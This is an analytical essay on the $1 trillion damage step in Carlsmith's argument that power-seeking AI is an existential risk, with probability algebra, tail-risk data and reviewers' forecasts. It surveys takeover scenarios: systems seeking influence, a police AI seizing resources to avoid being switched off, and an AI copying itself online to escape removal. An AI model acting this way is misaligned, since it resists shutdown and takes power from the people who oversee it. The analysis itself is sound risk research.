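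The group also has to exclude bystanders. In another example, one person poisons a man and a second kills him before the poison works. Parfit points out that the man would have escaped harm if both killers and some uninvolved person had all acted differently, but that doesn't make the uninvolved person a killer. He therefore limits the group to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This rules out AI systems that merely happened to be running on the grid. Sometimes there is more than one smallest group, as when five people do a job that needs four, but that doesn't affect a damage total as long as the estimator counts each loss once.

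Parfit later changed his mind about part of this. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) decided that people never need to appeal to the effects of what they do together. They can choose the act with the best expected result, given what others will probably do. When two developers' systems could each cause the blackout, fixing one does nothing if the other still fails. On this view, each developer should still fix its own system if there is a reasonable chance that the other will too. This changes how Parfit would judge the developers, but it doesn't change the blackout's $100 billion cost.

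### Harms too small to notice

Individual losses may be so small that nobody notices them. Parfit imagines a thousand thirsty, wounded men in a desert and a thousand people who each have a pint of water. If one person pours a pint into a shared water cart, each man gets a thousandth of a pint, which he may not be able to taste. If everyone contributes, each man gets a full pint. Someone who ignores imperceptible effects would have to conclude that no contribution matters.

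Small harms from many AI systems could add up to a large one. Suppose one system steals 50 cents from each of 100 million bank accounts. It takes $50 million, and hardly anyone will check. If 20,000 systems do the same over ten years, each account holder loses $10,000 and the total is $1 trillion. A damage estimate that excluded every charge below a dollar would miss all of it.

In a similar example from Parfit, a nuclear engineer dismisses a one-in-a-million daily chance that a component will fail and cause a catastrophe. But many reactors, each with many such components, would soon run that risk a million times. Developers who each dismiss a tiny chance that their own system will seek power could make the same mistake.

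It can be hard to identify the acts that belong in the sum. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees that imperceptible effects matter but thinks Parfit's examples are too simple, because he stipulates who contributed and what their contributions did. She points out that scientists can know how much the risk of liver cancer rises with exposure to vinyl chloride without knowing whether the exposure caused a particular patient's tumour. Polluters can exploit this uncertainty by saying that the other exposures needed to cause harm probably never happened. In a Michigan case about the drug DES, nobody could establish which manufacturer had harmed which victim, so the court divided liability among the manufacturers by market share.

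Shrader-Frechette would rather ask how much each act raises the probability of harm. Investigators of the bank thefts could similarly compare losses at banks that used the AI systems with losses at banks that did not. This might give a good estimate of the total without tracing every 50-cent charge. But it wouldn't show how much of the excess came from misaligned power-seeking rather than software bugs or human thieves using AI, and only losses from power-seeking count towards the fourth premise.

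### Does the total measure danger or use?

A sceptic could object that adding up unrelated incidents measures how widely people use AI more than how dangerous it is. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year. Even at $1 million per death, that is over $1 trillion of harm annually, so harm on this scale isn't in itself evidence of a coming takeover. Similarly, if 100 million AI systems each cause an average of $1,000 of damage a year, the total is $100 billion. Increasing the number of systems to a billion would raise the total to $1 trillion without making any system more dangerous.

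This is a good objection if failures are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely. Damage per system, or per dollar of useful work, would then be a better guide to how safe the technology is. But AI systems' failures may be correlated, because many of the systems could be copies of one model and share its faults.

Suppose there are 20,000 systems, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing $50 million of damage. On average, 200 systems fail each year and cause $10 billion of damage in total, whether or not their failures are related. The table compares systems with unrelated faults to copies that all fail on the same trigger, which has a 1% chance of occurring each year.

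| | Unrelated systems | Copies with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage per year | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Damage in a typical year | $8–12 billion | None |
| Damage in a year when the trigger occurs | No common trigger | $1 trillion |
| Chance of reaching $1 trillion within ten years | Practically zero | About 10% |

For most of the decade the copies would look safer than the unrelated systems, because they would probably have caused no damage. They would still be far more likely to meet the fourth premise, so past damage can be a very poor guide to the chance of a correlated failure.

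Most real cases would fall somewhere between the two columns. Carlsmith notes that the safety of different developers' systems can be correlated even if the developers never coordinate, for instance because alignment turns out to be easy or hard for everyone. He also thinks copies of a misaligned system might coordinate with one another much better than groups of humans do. The 20,000 small failures would be little evidence about the risk of disempowerment if they came from unrelated faults, but if they all came from one model, the obvious worry would be that every copy could fail on the same day.

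The sceptic's distinction between use and danger is also less clear when failures are correlated. The more banks, hospitals and armies rely on the same few models, the more damage one shared fault can do.

### Christiano's two routes to losing control

A failure of this kind is central to *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), one of the best-known accounts of how AI could go wrong. Christiano expects training to produce some systems that seek influence, rather than a single malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. He thinks these systems would mostly behave well at first, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company steals its customers' money or an automated police system seizes resources to avoid being switched off.

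Eventually society might depend so heavily on AI that it could not recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to cooperate, since they would put their position after a collapse ahead of pleasing people before it. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off the first few failures, and these would cause more by disrupting the conditions that other systems depend on. Christiano adds that if people get good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a serious response. Containing 20,000 small incidents would then be less reassuring than it looks.

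Damage from this cascade would clearly count towards the fourth premise, at least where influence-seeking systems caused it. Carlsmith cites a second scenario of Christiano's, probably this one, as an example of uncoordinated systems together causing a catastrophe. The timing is a difficulty, because the total might stay low for years and then pass a trillion dollars in the same few days that humans lose control. The events in the fourth and fifth premises would then happen almost together.

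In Christiano's other, slower route, AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, than the things they care about. Companies increase profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. People correct these problems for a while, but the corrections become too complicated for humans to manage and start to rely on the same kind of measurable targets. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

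Little of this would clearly count as damage from misaligned power-seeking. Theft and extortion would count if the systems were seeking power in ways their designers didn't intend. But a system that raises profits by manipulating customers may be doing what its owners asked, and the harm of misleading the public is hard to put in dollars. A reader's comment in an online discussion of the post, *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, rejects the view that these systems are mere tools, which would be a reason to exclude the whole scenario. If the comment is right, some of them could be APS systems and their capture of regulators could be misaligned power-seeking. Even so, the losses might never appear in the accounts, because Christiano expects looking prosperous to be one of the systems' goals.

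### Harm that weakens society

Christiano's cascade requires a society too dependent on AI to recover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that other kinds of harm could also weaken society's ability to recover. She contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event destroys humanity's prospects, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions erode society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Like Carlsmith, she compares the build-up of harm to greenhouse gas emissions. She cites his work as an example of the conventional, decisive view, but that description doesn't fit his argument well, since both of his relevant premises allow for many systems and neither requires a sudden event.

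In her illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and propaganda have ruined public debate, governments use AI to watch their citizens, and criminals break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, and distrust makes it harder for governments to restore order. Riots spread, regional conflicts become larger wars, and the systems that support civilisation fail together.

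The cost would run to many trillions of dollars, but most of it would not count towards Carlsmith's threshold because the harms come largely from people misusing AI, governments abusing it and companies replacing workers. Some of the hacked networks in the story have "agentic abilities", but Kasirzadeh doesn't say that an AI system launched the final attack for its own ends. If one did, the damage from the attack would count, but most of the years of social harm that made it so destructive still would not.

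Her account also implies that a simple sum of past damage would miss how much resilience a society has left. A $10 billion blackout may cost a healthy society little more than $10 billion, but the same blackout might cause a trillion dollars of losses in a society with fragile markets and no trust in government. Kasirzadeh wants monitoring systems that could detect when accumulated disruption is approaching a critical level, but she leaves it to other work to determine where that level lies.

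She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is much more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect harm to spread, but a weaker one to expect it to be permanent, since economies recovered from the pandemic.

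### Losing influence without any visible damage

A damage threshold is hardest to apply when no disaster occurs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could permanently lose influence "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep the public reasonably content.

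If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep humans in charge will fall behind those that don't. Workers will lose their wages and much of their bargaining power. A state funded by taxes on AI companies will need its citizens less, as is already true of some oil-rich states. Attempts to protect people in one area can also weaken them in another. For example, if the government supports everyone who has lost a job, those people will rely on it for income even though it no longer needs their work or taxes.

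In the milder version described by Kulveit and colleagues, people stay wealthy while their share of economic power shrinks, and rapid growth hides the change. In the more extreme version, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. People can keep losing economic power even if every AI system follows its instructions exactly.

Almost none of this would count under the fourth premise. In the milder version there may be no net financial loss, and if the systems are following their instructions, there is no misaligned power-seeking either. Even mass poverty in the extreme version would not count if it came from ordinary competition between obedient systems. Humans could therefore lose power peacefully while the total stayed at zero. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking other quantities, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major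 corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Each of these could show a loss of human influence even during an economic boom.

The usual focus on incidents makes gradual harm from many AI systems hard to classify. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and isn't defined by any single agent or event. An estimator who adds harm to the total only when there is an incident might never count this kind of harm.

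People might notice what was happening and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they leave out protest, political conflict and changes in public attitudes that could slow or reverse the process. This criticism is somewhat overstated for Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance. They expect competition to punish those who hold back, and they think AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest. But they don't show that resistance would usually fail, and a long, gradual process gives people many chances to resist. Jedlička also warns that the reaction to AI could lead to serious social conflict. Such conflict could easily cause a trillion dollars of damage, but it would not count towards the fourth premise if humans did the fighting.

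## How moving the threshold changes the probabilities

Raising the damage threshold lowers the probability of Carlsmith's fourth premise, because fewer failures meet it. It also excludes the milder failures, so a larger share of those that remain end in disempowerment, and the probability of the fifth premise rises. If disempowerment always causes more damage than the threshold, the two changes cancel and the estimated chance of disempowerment stays the same.

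### Why the product stays the same

Let D(t) mean that misaligned power-seeking causes more than t dollars of aggregate damage by 2070, and let E mean that it permanently disempowers almost all humans. All the probabilities below assume that the first three premises are true. A future with disempowerment either has damage above t or does not, so:

P(E) = P(E and D(t)) + P(E and not D(t))

If disempowerment always involves damage above t, the last term is zero. The other term equals P(D(t)) × P(E | D(t)), by the definition of conditional probability. Therefore:

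P(E) = P(D(t)) × P(E | D(t))

The fourth and fifth probabilities, on the right-hand side, both depend on the threshold t. Their product equals the left-hand side, which does not depend on t, so the product must be the same for every t low enough that all disempowerments would cause more than t in damage. In Carlsmith's estimate, the product is 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26.

The same result appears in the thousand imagined futures. A high-impact failure occurs in 135 of them, and 54 of those, or 40%, end in disempowerment. If a lower threshold raises the 135 to 188, the same 54 futures end in disempowerment, so the fifth probability falls to 54 out of 188, or 29%. The headline estimate stays at 5% because those 54 futures are unchanged and the other four premises do not mention damage.

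The formula doesn't require the damage to come before the disempowerment. If most of the damage happened during the takeover, the product of the probabilities would be the same, but the damage would pass the threshold too late to warn people.

Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises have to use the same damage threshold. He gives the fifth premise 40% partly because a trillion dollars of damage is very different from the disempowerment of humanity. That reason would be much weaker if the damage had already reached $100 trillion. Anyone who changes the threshold therefore has to reconsider the 40% as well as the 65% for the fourth premise.

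### An illustrative damage curve

To see how large the changes could be, we need the chance of damage exceeding each of several thresholds, called the exceedance probability. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes how to build a curve of these probabilities. An analyst lists the possible scenarios in order of damage, gives each a probability, and adds up the probabilities, starting with the most damaging scenario. The running total at each scenario is the chance of at least that much damage.

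Nobody has such a list for power-seeking AI, so the following curve is an invented illustration:

P(D(t)) = 0.65 × (t / $1 trillion)^−0.143

The illustration gives Carlsmith's 65% at $1 trillion. With its exponent, the probability falls to 26% at $600 trillion, where every remaining failure is a disempowerment. The McKinsey Global Institute's *Out of balance* estimates global wealth at the same $600 trillion, so the illustration treats disempowerment as at least as costly as losing everything people own.

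| Damage threshold | Fourth step: chance of a high-impact failure | Fifth step: chance of disempowerment, given the failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| $1 trillion | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| $10 trillion | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| $100 trillion | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| $600 trillion | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

Moving the threshold for only one of the two probabilities gives the wrong answer. Multiplying the 0.90 for a $100 billion failure by the 0.40 for a $1 trillion failure gives 0.36, which overstates the chance of disempowerment by more than a third. Carlsmith's wording makes it easy to err in the other direction, because he sometimes writes of "trillions of dollars". A reader who took that to mean $3 trillion would put the fourth step at about 0.56 on this curve. If they kept 0.40 for the fifth step, the product would be 0.22, which is too low.

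Counting damage differently has the same effect as moving the threshold. If leaving out deaths halves the total in every possible future, a $1 trillion threshold becomes as hard to reach as a $2 trillion threshold was before, so the two probabilities become 0.59 and 0.44. The unresolved questions about deaths, response costs and inflation therefore affect both steps, but they need not affect the estimate of disempowerment as long as the estimator answers them the same way each time.

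The formula stops working below about $49 billion, where it reaches a probability of 1. At $10 billion it gives an impossible 1.26. According to Kaplan and Garrick, a realistic curve plotted with both axes on logarithmic scales levels off at small losses, where its height is the probability of any damage at all, and drops as losses approach the maximum possible damage. The formula is a straight line on those scales, so it can describe only the middle of such a curve.

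The levelling-off also limits how far a lower threshold can reduce the fifth probability. If there is a 95% chance of any damage at all, the fifth probability cannot fall below 0.26 / 0.95, or about 27%, however low the threshold is.

### How quickly larger losses become rarer

The illustration has an extremely thick tail, meaning that very large losses are not much rarer than large ones. It follows a power law, so multiplying the size of a loss by ten always divides its probability by the same number. That number is only 1.4 here, but it is much larger in real data on disasters. The table gives this number for tail exponents collected in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024). A larger exponent means a thinner tail.

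| Type of loss | Tail exponent | How many times rarer a loss ten times as large is |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 0.143 | 1.4 |
| Nuclear accidents | 0.6–0.7 | 4–5 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6–0.7 | 4–5 |
| Some wind disasters | about 0.7 | 5 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 | 7 |
| Banks' operational losses | 0.7–1.2 | 5–16 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6–1.5 | 4–32 |

Cyber losses are probably the closest comparison, since one fault or attack can hit many organisations at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that had each hit at least two organisations. Insurers' payments don't show the full loss, because policies have deductibles and upper limits, so Henderson and colleagues measured each event by its number of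 victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from that year. The four events known to have cost around a billion dollars or more were all among the ten largest by this measure, which suggests that the number of victims is a reasonable though rough substitute for cost.

A power law with an exponent of 0.74 was a plausible fit to Henderson and colleagues' data. On that curve, an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times rarer. Extrapolating far beyond their data, they expect a $200 billion event about every 206 years on average and a $2 trillion event about every 906 years. These averages are very uncertain. Repeating the calculation on resampled data gave standard deviations of 621 and 4,486 years. Two curves with thinner tails fitted the data about as well as the power law.

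The frequencies are weak evidence about power-seeking AI because they come from a world without it. But if AI failures followed the cyber exponent, only about one in 114 of those above $1 trillion would go on to exceed $600 trillion. If we keep the 65% for the fourth step and still treat $600 trillion as the point of disempowerment, the fifth probability would be under 1% instead of 40%, and Carlsmith's estimate of existential catastrophe would fall from about 5% to about 0.1%. The product changes because the damage curve has changed. Moving the threshold along either curve would not change that curve's product.

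If disempowerment is that costly, the 40% figure rests on the assumption that AI failures have a much thicker tail than storms, earthquakes or cyberattacks. There is a reasonable case for this, because an AI system that has gained control of banks and computers can use them to gain control of more, whereas a hurricane does not grow stronger by destroying houses. Past a certain point, the people trying to stop the system may also lose the means to do so.

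The main counterargument is that people respond to large failures. Henderson and colleagues mention the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, during which companies not yet infected switched off their computers to protect them. Responses like this limit the worst losses and make the tail thinner. But a strategically aware AI system could anticipate the response, which NotPetya could not do. I therefore expect data on past cyber incidents to understate the tail for the systems Carlsmith has in mind, though we cannot tell from the data by how much.

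An estimator could accept the 26% chance of disempowerment and still think that failures short of it become rare as quickly as cyber losses do. The curve would then have a fixed part for disempowerment and a falling part for everything else:

P(D(t)) = 0.26 + 0.39 × (t / $1 trillion)^−0.74

The next table compares the two curves. At $100 billion the new formula gives more than 1, so the table shows 1.00.

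| Damage threshold | Fourth step, original curve | Fifth step, original curve | Fourth step, thinner tail | Fifth step, thinner tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.90 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| $1 trillion | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| $10 trillion | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| $100 trillion | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.95 |

With the thinner tail, raising the threshold from $1 trillion to $10 trillion nearly doubles the fifth probability. Most contained failures cost less than $10 trillion, so almost four in five failures above that amount are disempowerments. On the original curve, the share doesn't get that high until the threshold is about $100 trillion. How much the threshold affects the two credences therefore depends on the tail, which nobody can yet measure for AI.

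### When disempowerment does little damage

The derivation assumes that disempowerment always involves damage above the threshold. That may be false, for instance if AI systems gain power mainly by peaceful means. The term that was zero in the derivation is then positive, and multiplying the fourth and fifth probabilities leaves out futures in which humans lose power but damage stays below the threshold.

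Suppose the true chance of disempowerment, given the first three premises, is 30%, and 4 of those 30 percentage points come from cases where damage never exceeds $1 trillion. An estimator who uses a $1 trillion threshold and judges both steps perfectly will get 26%. If 8 of the 30 points come from cases where damage never exceeds $10 trillion, the same estimator will get 22% with a $10 trillion threshold.

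The general rule is:

P(D(t)) × P(E | D(t)) ≤ P(E)

The product is a lower bound on the chance of disempowerment. Raising the threshold can only lower the product or leave it unchanged, because every future with more than $10 trillion of damage also has more than $1 trillion. With Carlsmith's other credences, a 30% chance of disempowerment would imply a 5.9% chance of existential catastrophe. The estimate would be 5.1% with the $1 trillion threshold and 4.3% with the $10 trillion threshold.

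Carlsmith's adjustment for scenarios that don't fit all the premises could cover disempowerment that costs less than a trillion dollars, which breaks the fourth premise. However, the examples he lists all break one of the first three.

An estimator can also include the missing futures directly by adding P(not D(t)) × P(E | not D(t)). If there is a 35% chance that damage stays below $1 trillion, and an 11.4% chance of disempowerment in that case, the extra term is 4% and the total returns to 30%. Kaplan and Garrick similarly recommend adding an "other" category for scenarios that an analyst has failed to think of, and asking what probability it should have. Adding the term here is useful because it makes the estimator give an explicit figure for disempowerment with damage below the threshold, which is otherwise implicitly zero in the six-step argument.

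### What makes a threshold informative

If the product is the same or nearly the same at every threshold, there must be some other reason to prefer one. A threshold of $1 million would be useless because damage would almost certainly exceed it. The fourth probability would be close to 1, and the fifth would be the chance of disempowerment given that practically nothing has happened, which is the original problem. A threshold that only disempowerment could exceed would be no better. The fifth probability would be 1, because exceeding the threshold would prove that humans had lost power, but estimating the fourth would be just as hard as estimating the chance of disempowerment directly.

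A useful threshold leaves real uncertainty in both steps. Statisticians face a similar choice when they use computer simulations to estimate the chance of a rare event, such as a very large insurance loss. Simulating the whole process many times is inefficient if the event almost never happens. In multilevel splitting, they instead set intermediate levels of loss, estimate the chance of getting from each level to the next, and multiply the results. Cérou and Guyader (2014) explain in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* that, in the ideal case, the estimate varies least if the levels make all the steps equally likely.

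Two equally likely steps with a product of 0.26 would each have a probability of about 0.51. The threshold that gives this even split is about $5.5 trillion on the original illustrative curve and about $1.8 trillion on the curve with the thinner tail. Carlsmith's $1 trillion splits the uncertainty a little less evenly, at 0.65 and 0.40, but by this standard it is a fairly good choice on either curve.

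The comparison with simulation is limited because a simulation's errors come from random sampling and shrink when it runs for longer, while the errors in Carlsmith's credences come from not knowing how AI systems or the people around them will behave. Even in simulation, intermediate levels are mainly useful for rare events. When a fixed number of runs is shared between two equally likely steps, splitting is more accurate than a direct estimate only if the final probability is below about one in nine. The 26% probability of disempowerment is well above that, so the case for a damage threshold depends on whether it makes the question easier for people to think about.

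A threshold can also be useful without dividing the uncertainty evenly. Someone designing an alarm might want a low threshold so that people have time to react. Stix and colleagues sort events by severity, using a cutoff from a US national risk assessment to separate minor deviations from more serious losses of control. A cutoff can serve that purpose well even if nearly every serious AI failure would exceed it.

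### Taleb's objection to yes-or-no forecasts

Any single threshold discards information about the size of the damage. A failure that costs $1.1 trillion and one that costs $90 trillion both satisfy the fourth premise. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader who writes about extreme events, makes this objection to yes-or-no forecasts in general. He compares them to health insurance that pays a fixed sum if the customer is "very ill", whatever the illness.

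If the tail is thin, very few losses go far beyond a high threshold, so the threshold is a good guide to the size of the losses above it. If losses follow a power law with a tail exponent α greater than 1, the average loss above a high threshold is α / (α − 1) times the threshold. This multiple is 3 for an exponent of 1.5 and almost 8 for an exponent of 1.15. Taleb concludes that there is no typical "collapse" or "disaster" when tails are thick, so knowing that one will happen tells us little about how large the loss will be.

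For exponents of 1 or less, which include most of those in the table of disasters, the average is infinite. In practice, the average of past losses may never stabilize, because sooner or later a new loss is large enough to change it. Although the world contains a finite amount of money, Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models because such models often fit the data better than the alternatives. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cautions that nobody can be certain that any real dataset comes from such a model.

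Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give a formula for what a yes-or-no forecast leaves out. The expected damage from events above a threshold K is:

K × P(D(K)) + the area under the exceedance curve beyond K

Multiplying Carlsmith's 65% by $1 trillion gives only the first part, $0.65 trillion. On the original illustrative curve, with each disempowerment counted as $600 trillion, the full expected damage is about $182 trillion. Disempowerment accounts for $156 trillion of that, and failures that people contain account for the other $26 trillion. On the curve with the thinner tail, contained failures account for only about $7 trillion. Both curves match Carlsmith's 65% and 40%, so his credences alone don't determine which curve is right.

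Taleb and colleagues also point out that a small error in a probability can correspond to a huge error in the size of an event. On the original curve, the chance of damage above $1 trillion is 65%, and the chance of damage above about $3.2 trillion is 55%. Few people could say with confidence whether their credence in the fourth premise was 65% or 55%. If the tail is that thick, there is little point in arguing whether the threshold should be $1 trillion or $3 trillion.

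I think the objection is right about the cost of large failures, but it does less to weaken Carlsmith's conclusion. He is estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe rather than expected damage in dollars, and whether such a catastrophe happens is much closer to a real yes-or-no question than the size of a recession or a war. The fifth premise also recovers some of the information about size, because it covers whether the failure leads to disempowerment. But the argument loses the difference between a $2 trillion failure and a $50 trillion one that humanity recovers from, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing such failures.

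### Why use a yes-or-no event at all?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran forecasting tournaments for US intelligence agencies, has defended yes-or-no questions against Taleb. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the tournaments needed questions that would soon have clear answers, so that forecasters could learn from their mistakes. The organisers chose events that looked between 10% and 90% likely, because questions outside that range tend to be too easy or too hard to reveal skill. The paper also argues that everyone has to judge probabilities, since even someone who wants society to take precautions against extreme risks must decide which ones are too far-fetched to guard against.

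This reply partly supports Carlsmith's method. His 65% and 40% are inside the range that the tournaments used, though the final 5% is outside it. Breaking a small probability into moderate ones produces questions closer to those that good forecasters are known to answer well. But the tournaments also relied on quick feedback, and the fourth premise may not have an answer until 2070. Tetlock and colleagues concede that forecasting skill may fade towards zero as events become rarer. They also accept that researchers studying extreme outcomes should ask for a whole probability distribution.

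Evidence is mixed on whether breaking up a question improves the answer. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalysed two earlier studies in which people estimated a quantity by multiplying its parts. The method improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but it didn't help on six others. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments that are closer to Carlsmith's case, because business students built up probabilities from conditional ones. Their answers to 32 general-knowledge questions were more accurate and more consistent than direct answers. But general-knowledge questions are very different from questions about the future of AI, and the essay *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* argues that the case for multiplying probabilities in yes-or-no forecasts is weak. It proposes a simple experiment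 that would randomly assign forecasters to break up a question or answer it in their usual way.

As a compromise between one threshold and a complete damage curve, estimators could answer the fourth and fifth questions at $100 billion, $1 trillion, $10 trillion and $100 trillion. Each question would still be about a definite event, and the four answers to the fourth question would give a rough exceedance curve, including how thick its tail is.

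Asking at several thresholds would also expose mistakes. As the threshold rises, the product of the two answers should stay the same, or fall slightly if disempowerment can happen with little damage. So if someone's answers imply a 15% chance of disempowerment at $1 trillion and a 25% chance at $10 trillion, at least one of those answers must be wrong, and we can know this before 2070. Whether real forecasters would pass this test is an empirical question.

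## What forecasters said about the trillion-dollar step

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities on Carlsmith's premises and published twelve of the reviews. The reviewers considered only the $1 trillion threshold, so their answers can't be used for the consistency test, but they do show how people use the threshold in practice. Some reviewers who nearly agreed on the chance of disempowerment had very different ideas of how it would happen.

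### How the reviewers split the risk

The table gives each reviewer's probabilities for a high-impact failure (the fourth step) and for disempowerment after one (the fifth), along with their product. The last column gives each person's overall probability of existential catastrophe by 2070, which also depends on the other premises. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not fill in the questionnaire. His figures for the two steps are quick estimates from his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

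| Reviewer | Fourth step | Fifth step | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 95% | 95% | 90% | more than 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 30% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | 2% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 0.4% |
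| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 | more than 80% | far below 1% | below 1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |

Excluding Soares, the median reviewer gave 65% for the fourth step, the same as Carlsmith, and 50% for the fifth. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the reviewers could see Carlsmith's numbers when they gave their own. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, simply accepts the 65%.

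Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, have similar products, 13% and 9%. But Aschenbrenner expects large failures that people contain, while the engineer expects few large failures and thinks nearly all of them would end in disempowerment. If the first three premises were true and a trillion-dollar failure then happened, Aschenbrenner's probability of disempowerment would rise from 13% to 20%, and the engineer's from 9% to 90%. Asking forecasters only about disempowerment would have hidden this difference, which is a good reason to keep the damage step.

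The engineer's 10% comes from optimism that warning shots and feedback loops will let developers fix problems before the damage reaches a trillion dollars. The engineer also thinks Carlsmith's comparison with climate change is misleading, because far more people can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build APS systems. The 90% is consistent with this view, because by the time damage reaches a trillion dollars, many chances to correct the problem have already failed, and there is little reason to expect the next one to succeed.

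Aschenbrenner expects misaligned AI to do the damage before it is corrected. He finds losses on the scale of climate change plausible because a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of harm without powerful AI. But he thinks a misaligned system would face rivals, including other AI systems that people use for cyber defence, and that governments could cut off its computing power by blockading chip shipments or bombing data centres. His 20% mainly covers the catastrophic kinds of disempowerment. If he had included takeovers by only subtly misaligned systems, he would have raised the fifth probability and lowered the sixth.

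Carlsmith replies that competition between AI systems protects people only if people can keep up with those systems. A system that copied itself onto the internet might never be removed, and could become one more problem the world lives with. He also suspects that few systems would be frightening enough to provoke a worldwide moratorium but too weak to take over.

The fourth and fifth probabilities also depend on what each reviewer imagines when assuming the earlier premises. Thorstad gives the third premise a probability of 0.1%, so his 30% for a high-impact failure applies to a world he considers almost impossible. Wallace's fourth and fifth probabilities are pessimistic, but his overall estimate is lower than Carlsmith's because he gives only a 10% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070.

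Garfinkel found the two steps hard to judge separately. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he says he isn't sure what to picture when an AI system causes $1 trillion of damage. It might be a financial crash, a pandemic from a laboratory leak, a policy that slows economic growth or the collapse of a valuable company. Some of these would require much more alarming misalignment than others, so he would rather skip the fourth premise and estimate disempowerment directly.

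Carlsmith agrees that the premise is somewhat ambiguous. In another reply to Garfinkel, he gives the most weight to two kinds of disempowerment. In one, some AI systems gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. In the other, misaligned systems around the world gain power in different ways over a short period, perhaps less than five years. Both are closer to a single large failure than to decades of scattered incidents, which helps explain why he gives the fifth step as much as 40%.

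Nanda suggested treating warning shots as a separate premise. A reviewer who gives the fourth step a low probability may expect plenty of warnings, or may expect people to respond well to the few they get. Kokotajlo thinks there are many ways for suitable warning shots not to happen, and he expects society to respond badly even if they do. With Nanda's extra premise, readers could see which of these beliefs explains the gap between Kokotajlo's 90% and the engineer's 10%.

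### The superforecasters' estimates

Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions, mostly about near-term political and economic events. Open Philanthropy paid the company Good Judgment $231,000 to have a group of them review Carlsmith's report and make their own forecasts. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund connected to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over when FTX collapsed.

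Twenty-one superforecasters, working alone, answered almost the same questionnaire as the earlier reviewers. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and change their answers, and other superforecasters added their own forecasts there. After a last round of updates in May 2023, the company took the median of everyone's latest forecast on each question.

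| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, all steps so far | Superforecasters, all steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 20.8% | 41.8% |
| 4. High-impact failure | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
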